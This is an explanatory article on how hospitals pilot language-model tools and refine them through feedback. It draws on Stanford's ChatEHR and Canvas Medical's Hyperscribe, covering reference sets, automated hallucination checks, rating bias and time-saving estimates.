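# Piloting language models in hospitals and clinics: how feedback refines them and what a pilot can show

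## What a clinical pilot is and how feedback changes the system

In a clinical pilot, a hospital or clinic puts a language model into live use with only a few users, at a few sites or for a few weeks, to help decide whether to use it more widely. A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. The same model can summarise a patient's chart, draft a reply to a message or comment on a diagnosis, depending on its written instructions, called the prompt. Many hospitals run the model inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software clinicians use to read and write patient records. Some sources call this the electronic medical record.

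An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician on diagnosis, tests or treatment. Hospitals have reason to introduce decision support more slowly, because bad advice can alter treatment within minutes, whereas a scribe's mistakes appear in a draft note that the clinician should check before signing.

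American hospitals have adopted generative AI quickly. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% of non-federal acute care hospitals used generative AI inside the EHR in 2024, and that a further 24.7% planned to within a year. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, put the share at 61% for 2025, slightly above the 56.2% that had been using it or planning to. Their headline figure of 77% also includes tools outside the EHR, which the 2024 question did not cover. Ambient documentation was the most common use, reported by 73% of hospitals. AI for clinical decision support was reported by 54%, but that category also includes older predictive software.

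Research on live use has lagged behind. *Large Language Models in Real-World Clinical Workflows* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) searched the literature up to April 2025 and found four studies that met its criteria. In eye medicine, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (2025) counted 187 studies, of which four tested a model in real clinical work and none was a randomised trial. Both counts would be higher today. Still, a hospital that has to decide now will often rely heavily on its own pilot, so it matters what that pilot can and cannot show.

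### The usual order of tests

Writers on clinical AI broadly agree on a sequence for evaluating a system. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) gives a typical version, which starts with past records, then moves to a silent test, an early live study and a randomised trial, followed by surveillance.

Researchers test a model on past records to see whether it can do the task at all. They give it old cases and compare its answers with what clinicians did or with what experts think is right. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (2026) did this for 493 hospital admissions. The model's antibiotic choices matched a set of prescribing rules more often than the clinicians' choices did. The researchers warned against treating this as proof of safety or clinical superiority, because they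 had measured only agreement with the rules and had no data on how patients fared.

Old cases also leave out the conditions in which people will use the tool. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026) describes an eye-screening system, not a language model, that had reached specialist-level accuracy on past data. In Thai clinics, poor lighting and weak internet connections caused it to reject images or time out, and nurses' work suffered.

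In shadow mode, a hospital runs the model on live cases and logs its output without showing it to clinicians. This tests whether the model can handle the hospital's own patients and data as they arrive, including gaps and delays. Britain's National Health Service did this with a chest X-ray system, again not a language model. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes how the team used the shadow-mode results to choose the system's settings and write its safety documents. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has run a language model in shadow mode too.

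This stage has several names, including "silent trial", and they are used loosely. The antibiotic study was called a shadow-mode evaluation although the admissions it used had ended long before. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) concluded that methods vary and have not been standardised. Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration, is now writing guidance, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Until that guidance appears, two hospitals that both report a successful shadow test may have run quite different tests.

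Clinicians do not see the output in shadow mode, so the test cannot show what they would do with it. A limited live pilot can show whether they open the tool, follow bad advice, or ignore good advice because it comes too late in the visit. These behaviours can decide whether a project succeeds. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, found that successful adoption was more consistently associated with EHR integration, fit with the workflow and clinicians' involvement than with the algorithm's performance alone.

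A staged rollout then adds departments or sites one at a time, which tests whether the pilot's results hold among people who did not volunteer. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (2026) proposes an explicit decision to expand, revise or stop, based on evidence of safety, benefit and workflow fit that the hospital specified beforehand. Specifying the evidence in advance matters because a team that has spent months on a tool can nearly always find some encouraging number afterwards.

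Only a randomised trial directly tests whether the tool improves care or health. Assigning the tool at random means that, on average, the groups differ only in whether they receive it. It often makes sense to randomise groups rather than individual patients. For example, a cluster-randomised trial might assign all of one clinician's patients to the same arm, because the clinician cannot easily forget what the software taught them when they treat patients without it. A before–after study is a cheaper alternative that compares the same users before and after they receive a tool, with no separate control group. If a new triage nurse started in the same month, or the influenza season ended, any resulting change would look like an effect of the tool.

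A hospital can combine rollout and trial by randomizing the order in which sites receive the tool, a design called a stepped wedge. Many hospitals skip the trial. Use of these tools inside the EHR nearly doubled in a year, too fast for a trial to have preceded each deployment.

### DECIDE-AI, a guideline for the early live stage

*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) introduced DECIDE-AI, a 27-item checklist developed with 151 experts from 18 countries. It is for reporting small live studies in which the software's advice can affect real patients. Reporting standards for offline tests and large trials already existed or were in preparation, but there was none for this stage in between. The checklist covers whether the tool is clinically useful at small scale, whether it is safe, how people interact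 with it, and what a larger trial would need. Ambient scribes fall outside its strict scope, but most of its questions apply to them too.

The experts disagreed about whether a team may change the system during the evaluation. Such changes are hard to defend in a comparative trial because the result would no longer apply to any one version. But Vasey and colleagues accept repeated redesign in early evaluation, if the team does it safely and reports it openly, so that a fixed version can go into the later trial. The checklist therefore calls for a record of every modification, its date, the reason for it and any change in results that followed. Readers need this record because if a tool had four versions in eight weeks, an average over the whole period doesn't show how any one version performed, including the one the hospital is about to release.

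DECIDE-AI also makes a comparison group optional, on the grounds that small studies usually have too few patients and users for firm conclusions about efficacy. This is reasonable for a study meant to find faults, but it means a pilot can follow the guideline in full and still give no good estimate of benefit. According to the guideline itself, adherence is no sign of a study's methodological quality.

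### Process measures and outcome measures

A process measure records what clinicians do or write, such as the rated quality of a treatment plan. An outcome measure records what happens to patients, such as recovery, hospital admission or death. Pilots mostly report process measures because they have too few patients to detect changes in outcomes. If 2% of a clinic's patients need emergency admission within a week, a pilot with 400 patients would have about eight admissions. A tool that prevented a quarter of them would reduce the number to six, but chance alone commonly moves a count of that size by about three in either direction. The pilot could not detect a benefit this large, or an equally large harm. By contrast, each of the 400 visits produces a treatment plan that a reviewer can rate.

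*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026), a review of software that guides gallbladder surgery, treats technical, human, process and patient measures as complementary, not interchangeable. On this view, better technical performance may justify further testing, but researchers cannot assume that it prevents injuries. The same caution applies to language models. A model that prompts clinicians to write fuller plans will raise the plans' ratings even if patients receive the same medication as before.

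### What the feedback signals measure

During a pilot, the team runs a refinement loop in which it collects feedback and measurements, changes the system, and measures again. The team can learn quite different things from each kind of feedback and measurement.

| Signal | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether one user liked one output | The reason, and the opinion of everyone who did not click |
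| Free-text complaint | A particular fault, in the user's words | Faults that the user did not notice |
| Edits to a draft | The distance between the draft and what the clinician would sign | Whether an edit mended an error or only the style |
| Accepted or ignored advice | Whether the clinician's action agreed with the advice | Whether the advice was right, and whether it changed anything |
| Survey | How useful, safe or tiring users find the tool | What they actually do, and the views of those who gave up on it |
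| Expert review | Accuracy and completeness against the record | Cases outside the reviewed sample |
| Usage log | Adoption, meaning the share of eligible users or visits in which the tool is actually used | Why people use it or avoid it |

Voluntary feedback is also scarce, as Stanford's hospital found with its chart-reading tool, ChatEHR, and it tends to focus on errors that are easy to notice. A clinician who knows the patient may spot an unsupported claim, which is a statement in a model's summary that the record does not contain (a hallucination) or contradicts (an inaccuracy). Omissions are harder to spot because nothing on the screen is wrong. For chart summaries, *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* therefore recommends that hospitals measure omitted high-risk information as well as fidelity to the source. This requires expert reviewers with the full record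 open. Reviewers often score an output against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that one case.

Acceptance rates need particular care because the log doesn't show whether clinicians read the suggestions they accepted. A 95% acceptance rate could mean that the tool's suggestions are excellent or that clinicians have stopped reading them.

### What a team can change

The prompt is the easiest thing to change, because a team only has to edit written instructions and the next output follows the new version. The team can also move an alert threshold, which usually means choosing between interrupting clinicians less often and catching more problems. It can change which data the system retrieves from the record and passes to the model, or redesign the interface, for example by placing a warning before the prescription instead of after it. Training staff changes how people use the tool but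 not the software itself. The team can also replace the underlying model or train it further, which alters its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds.

Most refinement loops change the prompt and the workflow rather than the model's weights. One reason is that most hospitals don't own the models they use. Richwine and colleagues found that 85% of US hospitals with generative AI used tools from third-party developers and 61% used tools from their EHR supplier. Only 29% reported tools of their own, and the researchers think that these are mostly commercial models that hospitals have adapted, for example by prompt engineering. Developers of clinical products also often leave the weights unchanged. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a note-writing agent whose makers answered complaints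 with new prompts, a new speech-to-text supplier, a redesigned control panel and advice to customers. So when a hospital says that its system "learned" from clinicians' feedback, it usually means that staff learned from the feedback and rewrote the system's instructions.

### One complaint, followed through the loop

Suppose thirty physicians are piloting a tool that summarises charts. One of them clicks thumbs down on a summary and writes, "Says she takes apixaban. Cardiology stopped it three weeks ago." Apixaban is a blood thinner, and the patient had been bleeding.

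The team first checks that nobody has acted on the summary, and searches the logs for other patients with the same problem. Then it looks for the cause in the log, which holds the prompt, the retrieved documents and the model's output. The retrieved documents do not mention that apixaban was stopped, so the fault lies in the retrieval step rather than in the model or the prompt. The system had fetched the ten latest physicians' notes, one of which listed apixaban, but the cardiology nurse had recorded the stop in a telephone note and in the medication list. Because the model summarised the notes it was given correctly, the obvious first remedy, a stricter prompt about accuracy, would not have corrected the error.

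The team makes two changes: the system will now retrieve telephone notes and the medication list, and the prompt will tell the model to take current medicines only from that list. It tests them one at a time. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (2026) explains that nobody can securely credit an improvement to one part of a system, such as the model, data, prompt or interface, unless the other parts stay constant as far as practicable.

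The team runs both versions on the reference set, a fixed collection of 120 cases with expert-approved answers that it reruns whenever the system changes. The old version misstates a current medicine in nine cases. The new retrieval reduces that to four, and adding the new prompt reduces it to one. In the remaining case, the patient's medication list is itself out of date. Changing the software won't fix that, so the ward has to keep its lists up to date.

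In three cases, the rerun also shows that the summary now leaves out an allergy that the old version included, apparently because the longer material crowds it out. The team adds an instruction that every summary must state allergies, runs all 120 cases again, and finds that the summaries include the allergies and still get the medicines right. It also adds the apixaban patient to the set as case 121, so that later runs will show if that fault returns.

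The team gives the new version to the thirty pilot users first and keeps the old one ready to restore. Over the next two weeks, complaints about medicines stop. Physicians who had stopped reading the summaries would not complain either, so the team asks two pharmacists to check fifty new summaries against the full records. These summaries cover patients outside the reference set, because the team has tuned the system to the 121 cases in that set and a good score on them is now weaker evidence.

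## Stanford's ChatEHR, from 15 test users to the whole hospital

Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, built ChatEHR so that clinicians could question a language model about a patient's record without leaving the EHR. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) covers the system from small tests in 2024 through its first three months of general use in late 2025. The team used reference sets to check fixed tasks, much as in the apixaban example. Because users can ask the chat tool anything, the team had to check its answers in other ways.

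### Automations and open chat

In January 2024, Stanford gave its staff SecureGPT, a web application for using language models securely with patient data. Staff had to copy text from the chart and paste it in, which limited its use for long records. ChatEHR fetches the record itself and places it in the model's context window, which holds the text the model can process at once. If the record is too long, ChatEHR splits it, sends the parts to the model in parallel and combines the answers.

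Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) explains that early versions of ChatEHR used a database that the hospital updated only once a night, but clinicians needed current information. The engineers tried combining the database with live messages from hospital systems, but the two sources were hard to reconcile. They then switched to a standard data format called FHIR, which let them read the record in near real time.

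ChatEHR can run as an automation or as a chat. An automation applies a fixed prompt to a fixed selection of data, often for many patients at a time. During the chat pilot, Stanford University (2025) described an automation that screens records for patients who could move to a unit at the affiliated Sequoia Hospital, which would free beds at the main hospital. In the chat form, a clinician opens a tab in one patient's chart, chooses which dates and types of data to load, and types a question.

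### Two small automation pilots

The team piloted two automations between February and October 2024. One ran for six weeks in an ear, nose and throat clinic. Before each visit, it summarised the patient's symptoms, medicines, imaging results and reason for referral from a year of notes. Three physicians saw 29 patients this way, and about two-thirds of the summaries were usable. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under half to about four-fifths. This result justified more work on the idea, but a clinic could not use it to predict how many summaries its physicians would have to rewrite.

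The other pilot drafted end-of-shift summaries for nurses from medicines, measurements and flowsheets, the tables in which nurses chart observations. The team wrote the prompt around an ideal note for a patient with acute chest pain, and six nurses rated the drafts for correctness, completeness, conciseness and harm. Only one-eighth of the drafts were usable, and Shah and colleagues concluded that both the prompt and the choice of data needed significant refinement. The shift summaries may have fared worse than the clinic summaries partly because they required picking out the important events from hours of readings, whereas the clinic summaries condensed notes that clinicians had already written as prose.

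The pilots gave the team a repeatable method. Experts in the task help write the prompt and the reference set, engineers fetch the kinds of data the task needs, and the output appears where staff already work. Neither pilot task is among the seven automations listed on the team's public page, Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*. Most of those seven pick out patients or documents for a person to review, such as candidates for hospice care or possible surgical infections. Reviewers can usually answer this kind of yes-or-no question faster than they can judge a page of prose.

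### The chat pilot and the release

The chat pilot began in January 2025 with 15 users and had about 150 when it ended in June, although Shah and colleagues also give August as the date it reached 150. By the end, users had held about 3,000 chat sessions. Word of mouth created a waiting list, so the later users were probably keener on the tool than the average clinician.

The team ran two surveys, held group and individual sessions, and interviewed 15 clinicians and administrative staff about their work and what they wanted from the tool. It also surveyed 40 nursing leaders, but they had seen only screenshots and videos, so they could not report problems that appear in use. A core team then ranked the requests by feasibility and likely clinical impact.

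Many of the resulting changes concerned data. The team added live data feeds and records from other hospitals, and let users choose the time range and types of data to load. After the release, more than half of all sessions used outside records, which suggests they met a common need. One pilot user described a lymph node biopsy on which almost 70 stains had failed to identify the cancer. ChatEHR retrieved a diagnosis from another hospital, which specialists then confirmed. Each addition also raised expectations. Once users had outside records, they immediately wanted scanned documents too.

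The team chose the system's standing prompt in a separate test. It tried three versions on five questions about each of ten patients, and a physician scored the 150 answers. Accurate and complete answers earned one point, incomplete answers half a point, and wrong or unhelpful answers zero. The winning version instructed the model to use only the patient's notes and to say when they did not contain the answer. The test was small and had only one judge, and its questions were about diagnosis, clinical findings and treatment plans, whereas the most common request in practice was for a summary.

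Stanford's leadership approved a wider release in August, and on September 9, 2025 the hospital opened the chat tool to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. New users first watched a training video, which stressed that they must verify the model's output before relying on it. In about three months, 1,075 people completed the training, about 15% of those eligible. Only about 729 of them had used the tool in two or more calendar weeks, and about 100 used it on a typical day, though Shah and colleagues call all 1,075 routine users. By July 2026 the tool had more than 3,400 active users, according to Shah Lab.

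### Monitoring fixed tasks and open chat

Stanford monitors each tool for system integrity, performance and impact. System integrity means the software runs without failed requests, long delays or missing data. Performance means the outputs are accurate. Impact means people act on the outputs and doing so brings the intended benefit.

Clinicians' agreement with a tool's suggestions doesn't always lead to a change in care, as the hospice automation shows. Clinicians gave positive feedback on 81% of its suggestions, meaning they agreed that the patient was or might become suitable, but only 20% of the patients they confirmed were referred to inpatient hospice care. This gap isn't necessarily a fault, because a suitable patient may decline or not be ready yet. But a hospital that measured only agreement would overestimate how much the tool had changed care. The 81% also covers only flagged patients,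 so it doesn't measure how many suitable patients the automation missed.

For each automation, the team keeps a reference set that includes a copy of the relevant records, and reruns the automation on it whenever a supplier updates or retires the underlying model. The team also fetches some of those patients' data again to compare with the stored copy, which can expose a broken data feed even if the model has not changed. Clinicians' agreements and corrections from daily use are added to the set. Because the task stays the same, a falling score is a sign that something has gone wrong.

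In open chat, the user decides the task. When the team grouped the questions from the first three months, it found 849 different medical tasks. Of the 20 most common, only ten matched a task in MedHELM, a collection of medical tests the team had used when choosing its models. These counts are approximate, since clinicians who checked 100 questions agreed with the automatic grouping only about 70% of the time. A reference set written before the release would mostly have tested the questions the team expected. The team's *Nature Medicine* article, *Lessons from deploying the ChatEHR system at Stanford Medicine*, concludes that benchmarks are not enough for monitoring clinician-driven interactions.

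Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose monitoring the abilities that many tasks share, such as summarising, instead of each task separately. They imagine a hospital with three summarising tools, each of which occasionally leaves something out. Each tool gets too few complaints for the hospital to see a pattern, but the combined complaints show that the tools leave things out when the input is too long.

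Stanford did something similar when it checked the chat tool's summaries across all diseases and departments. This made the problem manageable, but summaries were only about 30% of the responses in the post-release sample. The check did not cover the rest, which included answers to direct questions such as whether a patient had recently received chemotherapy.

### Counting unsupported claims

The check tests whether the record supports what the summary says. Software cuts both into overlapping passages of 500 characters and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each summary passage, it retrieves up to 200 record passages with the most similar meaning. Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checks whether they support every clinically relevant fact in the summary passage. It labels each unsupported claim as either a hallucination, such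 as a procedure that the record does not mention, or an inaccuracy, such as a laboratory value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5.

This method lets a hospital check hundreds of summaries without asking clinicians to reread the charts, but the counts are imperfect. If the software fails to retrieve the right passage, a true statement counts as a hallucination. Gemini can also misjudge the evidence. The method cannot detect omissions, because it checks only what the summary contains. Longer summaries will tend to have higher counts because they contain more claims. The counts also give a wrong vaccination date the same weight as a wrong dose.

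Shah and colleagues applied the check to summaries from July 2025, before the wider release, and to a sample from the first three months after it.

| | July 2025 | September 9 to December 1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with no more than one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

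The average fell by 0.16, or about 6%, and nearly all of the fall was in inaccuracies. Chance could explain a change of this size. If errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.09, which makes the fall about 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about two. Errors probably cluster in long or confusing records, which would make the standard error larger. The rise from 44% to 50% is right at the threshold under the same assumption, so it is not firm evidence of improvement either.

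The two samples also came from different users with different questions. If the new users asked for shorter summaries, the count would fall even if the software were no better. To test for an improvement, the team would have to run the old and new versions on the same requests.

The comparison is more useful as a check for deterioration. The wider release brought in many people who had not taken part in the months of feedback sessions, and the hospital had reason to fear that they would get worse results. The error count did not rise noticeably, but it was already high, and half of all summaries after the release still contained two or more unsupported claims.

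A manual review of the July sample found that most errors involved the order of events, numbers, who had done something, or the overall plan of care. In one kind of error, the summary presented tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. Mistakes like these can look plausible to someone who hasn't opened the record.

The hospital therefore depended heavily on users to verify what they read, but the tool did not make this easy. Medical Economics (2025) reported in June that the team was working on citations to show where in the chart each piece of information came from. In 2026, Shah and colleagues still listed automatic citations as a planned improvement. They also warned that users may check less as they get used to the tool, and recommended tracking how often users open the source documents.

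### Few users give feedback, and they are not typical

In the first three months after the release, about 5% of users rated any answers, and two-thirds of the ratings were positive. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, later examined just over seven months of use, up to April 2026, and found ratings on 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. These figures do not show a decline, because the 5% is a share of users and the 1.6% is a share of interactions. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, did find that feedback fell at a Belgian hospital after a pilot became a hospital-wide service.

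Residents, who are physicians in specialist training, used ChatEHR often but rarely rated it. Registered nurses and staff in primary care and inpatient units gave ratings at a much higher rate. After Unell and colleagues removed follow-up questions and incomplete entries, 878 ratings remained, 189 from registered nurses and only 21 from residents. If the team fixed the most frequent complaints first, it would tend to fix nurses' problems before residents', even if residents' problems were more common.

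The team could give residents' ratings more weight, but this would not correct for differences between residents who rate answers and those who don't. Users rejected one-third of the 878 rated answers. If dissatisfied users were three times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating, the true rejection rate would be about 14%. If satisfied users were three times as likely, it would be 60%. The team cannot tell from the ratings alone which is closer to the truth.

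A thumbs up also does not establish that an answer is correct. In the first three months, 73% of ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive, although the automated check found at least two unsupported claims in half of all summaries. Users may have missed the errors or considered them trivial.

Duke University's hospitals have a similar tool called Scout. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an organised review that tested discharge summaries and found that the model sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. Ordinary users could easily have missed the mistake, because only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical documentation could spot it. The team instructed the model to copy medication information word for word and never to calculate doses, first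 for this task and later for every Scout user.

Even when users rate few answers, the ratings can help a team decide what to test. At Stanford, users rejected 47% of rated answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 26% of those from its newer GPT-4.1 mini. The newer model may be better, or the two may have handled different kinds of cases, because ChatEHR chooses a model partly by the length of the record. The team could find out by running both models on the same questions and having clinicians compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

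### Asking for feedback on every summary

In a separate pilot of a tool that summarised inpatients' charts, clinicians gave feedback on a much larger share of the outputs than ChatEHR's users did. From July 4 to September 5, 2025, 26 clinicians generated 783 summaries, and the pilot team asked for feedback on every one. Clinicians rated 172 (22%) and marked 107 of these as helpful and free of errors. Among the other 65, the most common problem was inaccurate or missing information, which affected 31.

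Clinicians also wrote comments on 124 summaries. Because sorting comments by hand is slow, the team used a language model to split them into 331 points, label each by topic, and mark it as positive or negative. Physicians reviewed the labels and refined the model's instructions several times.

From the sorted comments, the team could choose what to investigate first. Of 26 points about summaries of laboratory results, 21 were negative, as were all six about the dates shown. Seven of the 11 points about citations were positive. But these counts do not measure how often a fault occurs. One clinician could have written all six complaints about dates, and even in a small pilot that asked for feedback every time, clinicians left 78% of the summaries unrated.

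### Predicting which answers users will reject

Unell and colleagues tried to make more use of ChatEHR's few ratings by predicting which answers a user would reject. Their predictor runs before the language model has written anything and uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no result. Its inputs are the meaning of the question, the user's job and department, and which language model will answer. The researchers trained it on eight weeks of ratings, used the next four weeks to choose its settings, and tested it on the following 19 weeks, adding each week's ratings to the training data after testing on them.

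The predictor achieved an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.719. This means that for a randomly chosen pair of one rejected and one accepted answer, the predictor gives the rejected answer the higher risk about 72% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1.

The predictor's usefulness depends on the risk threshold at which the system acts. The test period contained 168 rejected answers and 259 accepted ones. At a strict threshold, the predictor flagged only 25 answers, 22 of which users had rejected, but it missed the other 146 rejections. At the most lenient threshold, it caught 167 of the 168 rejections but also flagged 248 accepted answers. Warnings would have appeared on 97% of answers, and users would soon have learned to ignore them. An intermediate threshold caught 138 rejections with 125 false alarms.

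Unell and colleagues suggest using the strict setting to withhold answers and the lenient one to trigger warnings or extra checks. The lenient setting makes more sense for automatic checks that don't need users' attention than for warnings, but it flags 97% of answers, so the hospital could check them all almost as easily.

The predictor estimates whether a user will reject an answer, which is different from whether the answer is wrong. A user may reject a correct answer because it is too long or lacks a detail they wanted, and may accept a wrong answer because it looks right. Without the question itself, the predictor's AUROC was still 0.715, so nearly all of its power came from the user's job, the department and the choice of model.

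In cardiology, for example, physicians rejected nine of the ten answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. One physician complained of false information. Another said that a summary had omitted the patient's pacemaker, earlier stents and admission for cardiogenic shock, a condition in which the heart cannot pump enough blood. Unell and colleagues suggest that the physicians expected more specific information, while a general summary may have been enough for the nurse practitioners' work. But the nurse practitioners may have received equally faulty answers and not noticed. Someone would have to compare the answers with the patients' records to tell which explanation is right.

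A hospital should settle this before it lets such a predictor withhold answers. Patient flow coordinators, who help arrange patients' movement through the hospital, rejected 69% of the answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 17%. The system would therefore tend to refuse coordinators more often, even if their answers were just as accurate. It would also catch few of the errors that users consistently miss, which are the errors most likely to affect a patient's care.

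### What the time-saving estimate assumes

Michael Pfeffer, Stanford's chief information and digital officer, said that emergency physicians in the pilot spent 40% less time reviewing charts when they took over patients, according to VentureBeat. Shah and colleagues did not measure the time saved by the chat tool as a whole. They assumed a figure and estimated a benefit of about $2.2 million a year.

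Their calculation starts with about 100 daily users who each ask about three questions. If each answer saves 10 minutes, the total is 50 hours a day. At $120 an hour, this is worth $6,000 a day, or $2.19 million over 365 days. The numbers of users and questions reflect actual use, but the 10 minutes is an assumption. If each answer saves 2 minutes, the total falls to 10 hours a day, worth $1,200, or $438,000 a year.

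A randomised trial at Duke gives some idea of which assumption is more realistic. Yeh and colleagues report that Scout reduced the time needed for a task by 37.6%. At that rate, a tool saves 10 minutes only on a task that would otherwise take almost 27 minutes, and 2 minutes on a task of just over five. Summarising a long and complicated record might well take 27 minutes, but finding out whether a patient has had recent chemotherapy usually should not.

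Scout's users estimated that they saved 5 to 15 minutes per patient, whereas Stanford credits 10 minutes to each question. Its users asked about 1.4 questions per conversation, so the assumed saving is about 14 minutes each time someone consults a chart. Any estimate should also subtract the time users spend checking the answers, which could be substantial because half of the summaries contained two or more unsupported claims.

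Even the lower estimate is more than 20 times the chat tool's annual model fees of about $20,000. The comparison leaves out the salaries of the people who built and maintain ChatEHR, for which Shah and colleagues give no figure. It also counts every saved minute as money saved, although a few minutes scattered through a shift may not be enough for anyone to see another patient. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the Sequoia transfer automation, which spares case managers from reviewing about 120 charts a day. That review would take roughly four hours, but the case managers do not complete four more hours of other work.

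The larger benefit they project from that automation is at least $2.4 million a year in additional revenue from 1,700 transfers, which free beds for sicker patients. Case managers were already finding suitable patients by reading charts, so some of those transfers might have happened anyway. The hospital would need to compare transfers with and without the automation before crediting it with the full amount.

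## Hyperscribe, a note-writing agent revised through clinicians' complaints

Canvas Medical, a San Francisco company that sells an EHR, launched an ambient scribe called Hyperscribe in March 2025 (Sohail, 2025, *Canvas Medical Launches Hyperscribe, an Open Source AI Copilot for Clinicians*). Hyperscribe makes separate entries in the chart while the clinician and patient are still talking, whereas many scribes draft one long note after the visit. Because it does the same job at every visit, Canvas could test each new version on a fixed reference set, which Stanford could not do for open chat. Shah and colleagues at Canvas, a different team from the one behind ChatEHR, describe how they combined these tests with clinicians' complaints.

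### From audio to chart entries

Hyperscribe processes the audio in short segments, each in four stages. Suppose a clinician says, "Let's check your thyroid." The first stage produces a transcript that labels who spoke. In the second, a language model picks out instructions (things to record or do) and matches each one to an action that the EHR supports, here a laboratory order. The third stage fills in the action's fields, such as the name of the test. The fourth adds information from the patient's chart and creates the entry. Processing takes a median of 8.1 seconds per segment.

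Canvas withholds the full chart until the last stage so that the model does not record an old diagnosis as though someone had mentioned it that day. Hyperscribe can also revise earlier entries based on later segments. For example, if the clinician names a diagnosis at the end of the visit, Hyperscribe can change how it described the symptoms.

The software logs the prompt and the model's response at every stage, so the team can trace a wrong entry to the stage that produced it. In tests, 6.6% of attempts to write a note had at least one technical error, usually because the model's output was in the wrong format. Automatic retries raised the completion rate to 99.6%, but completed notes can still contain false diagnoses that are correctly formatted.

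### From a complaint to a release

In late 2025, clinicians at practices that had adopted Hyperscribe early could send comments during or after a visit. One wrote that the history in a patient's chart was nearly perfect, except that Hyperscribe had "misattributed her discussion of her dad's psychiatric issues as her issues."

The team placed this comment under the theme of speaker misattribution, which covered eight of the 107 comments. It traced the fault to the second stage, where the prompt gave only vague instructions for telling speakers apart. The team rewrote the prompt to distinguish the patient, the clinician and family members, and switched to a speech-to-text supplier that was better at recognising speakers. Under Canvas's rules, a changed version must run on all 823 cases in the reference set, and the team compares its scores with those of earlier versions before release. After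 the changes, comments about misattribution fell to two.

The team made two changes, so it is unclear from this decrease which one helped. The new supplier probably would not have prevented the original error, because the patient herself was speaking and the model had to work out whom she was talking about. Better speaker recognition should help more with another fault clinicians noticed while reviewing test notes, where Hyperscribe recorded a clinician's personal anecdote as the patient's history.

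The test on 823 cases would not settle whether the fix worked either, because correcting a fault that appears in only a few cases would hardly change the overall score. A more sensitive test would compare the old and new versions only on cases in which patients discuss their relatives' illnesses.

The other comments led to different kinds of change. Some comments belong to more than one theme.

| Theme | Comments | Example | Main response |
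|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete entries | 42 | The plan was only one sentence long | A new way of detecting instructions, new data formats and custom prompts |
| Praise | 26 | Better capture of medicines and allergies | None needed |
| Workflow and controls | 22 | The user could not stop a paused recording | Separate play, pause and stop buttons |
| Wrong level of detail | 18 | The note almost transcribed the conversation | Custom prompts with examples of the preferred style |
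| Speaker misattribution | 8 | A father's illness became the patient's | A new prompt and speech-to-text supplier |

Clinicians' complaints from live use were essential for finding faults like the one with paused recordings. The reference set could not have exposed it, because nobody presses a button when the software runs on a stored transcript.

Counting comments by theme does not show how serious they are. Shah and colleagues give "cross-patient data contamination" with an unclear cause as an example of a possible investigation outcome that needs more research. Even one case of a patient's information reaching another's chart matters more than many complaints about buttons, so a hospital should track such faults separately.

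### How 20 clinicians wrote the rubrics

Of the 823 cases, 736 are extracts from real visits by 168 patients and 87 are synthetic. Each contains part of a transcript and the patient's history, and most also contain the note as it stood when that part of the visit began. The synthetic cases cover situations that were rare in the real ones, but their dialogue was unnaturally tidy, with speakers taking turns and answering directly. Clinicians recognised these cases as synthetic in 95 of 110 assessments.

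In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) explain how the team turned clinicians' judgments into a test that software can repeat. For each case, a clinician compared three to five notes from different versions of Hyperscribe and chose the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote criteria, typically five, and weighted each by clinical importance. A second clinician did the same independently.

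To score a new note, a language model judges how fully it meets each criterion, from 0 to 1. The score is the weighted average:

score = 100 × (sum of weight × fulfilment) ÷ (sum of weights)

Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 5 to recording that it was the father who had depression, 3 to recording a change of medicine, and 2 to not repeating what the chart already contains. A note that fails only the first criterion scores 50%. All the weights are positive, so an invented diagnosis does not lower the score unless one of the criteria covers it.

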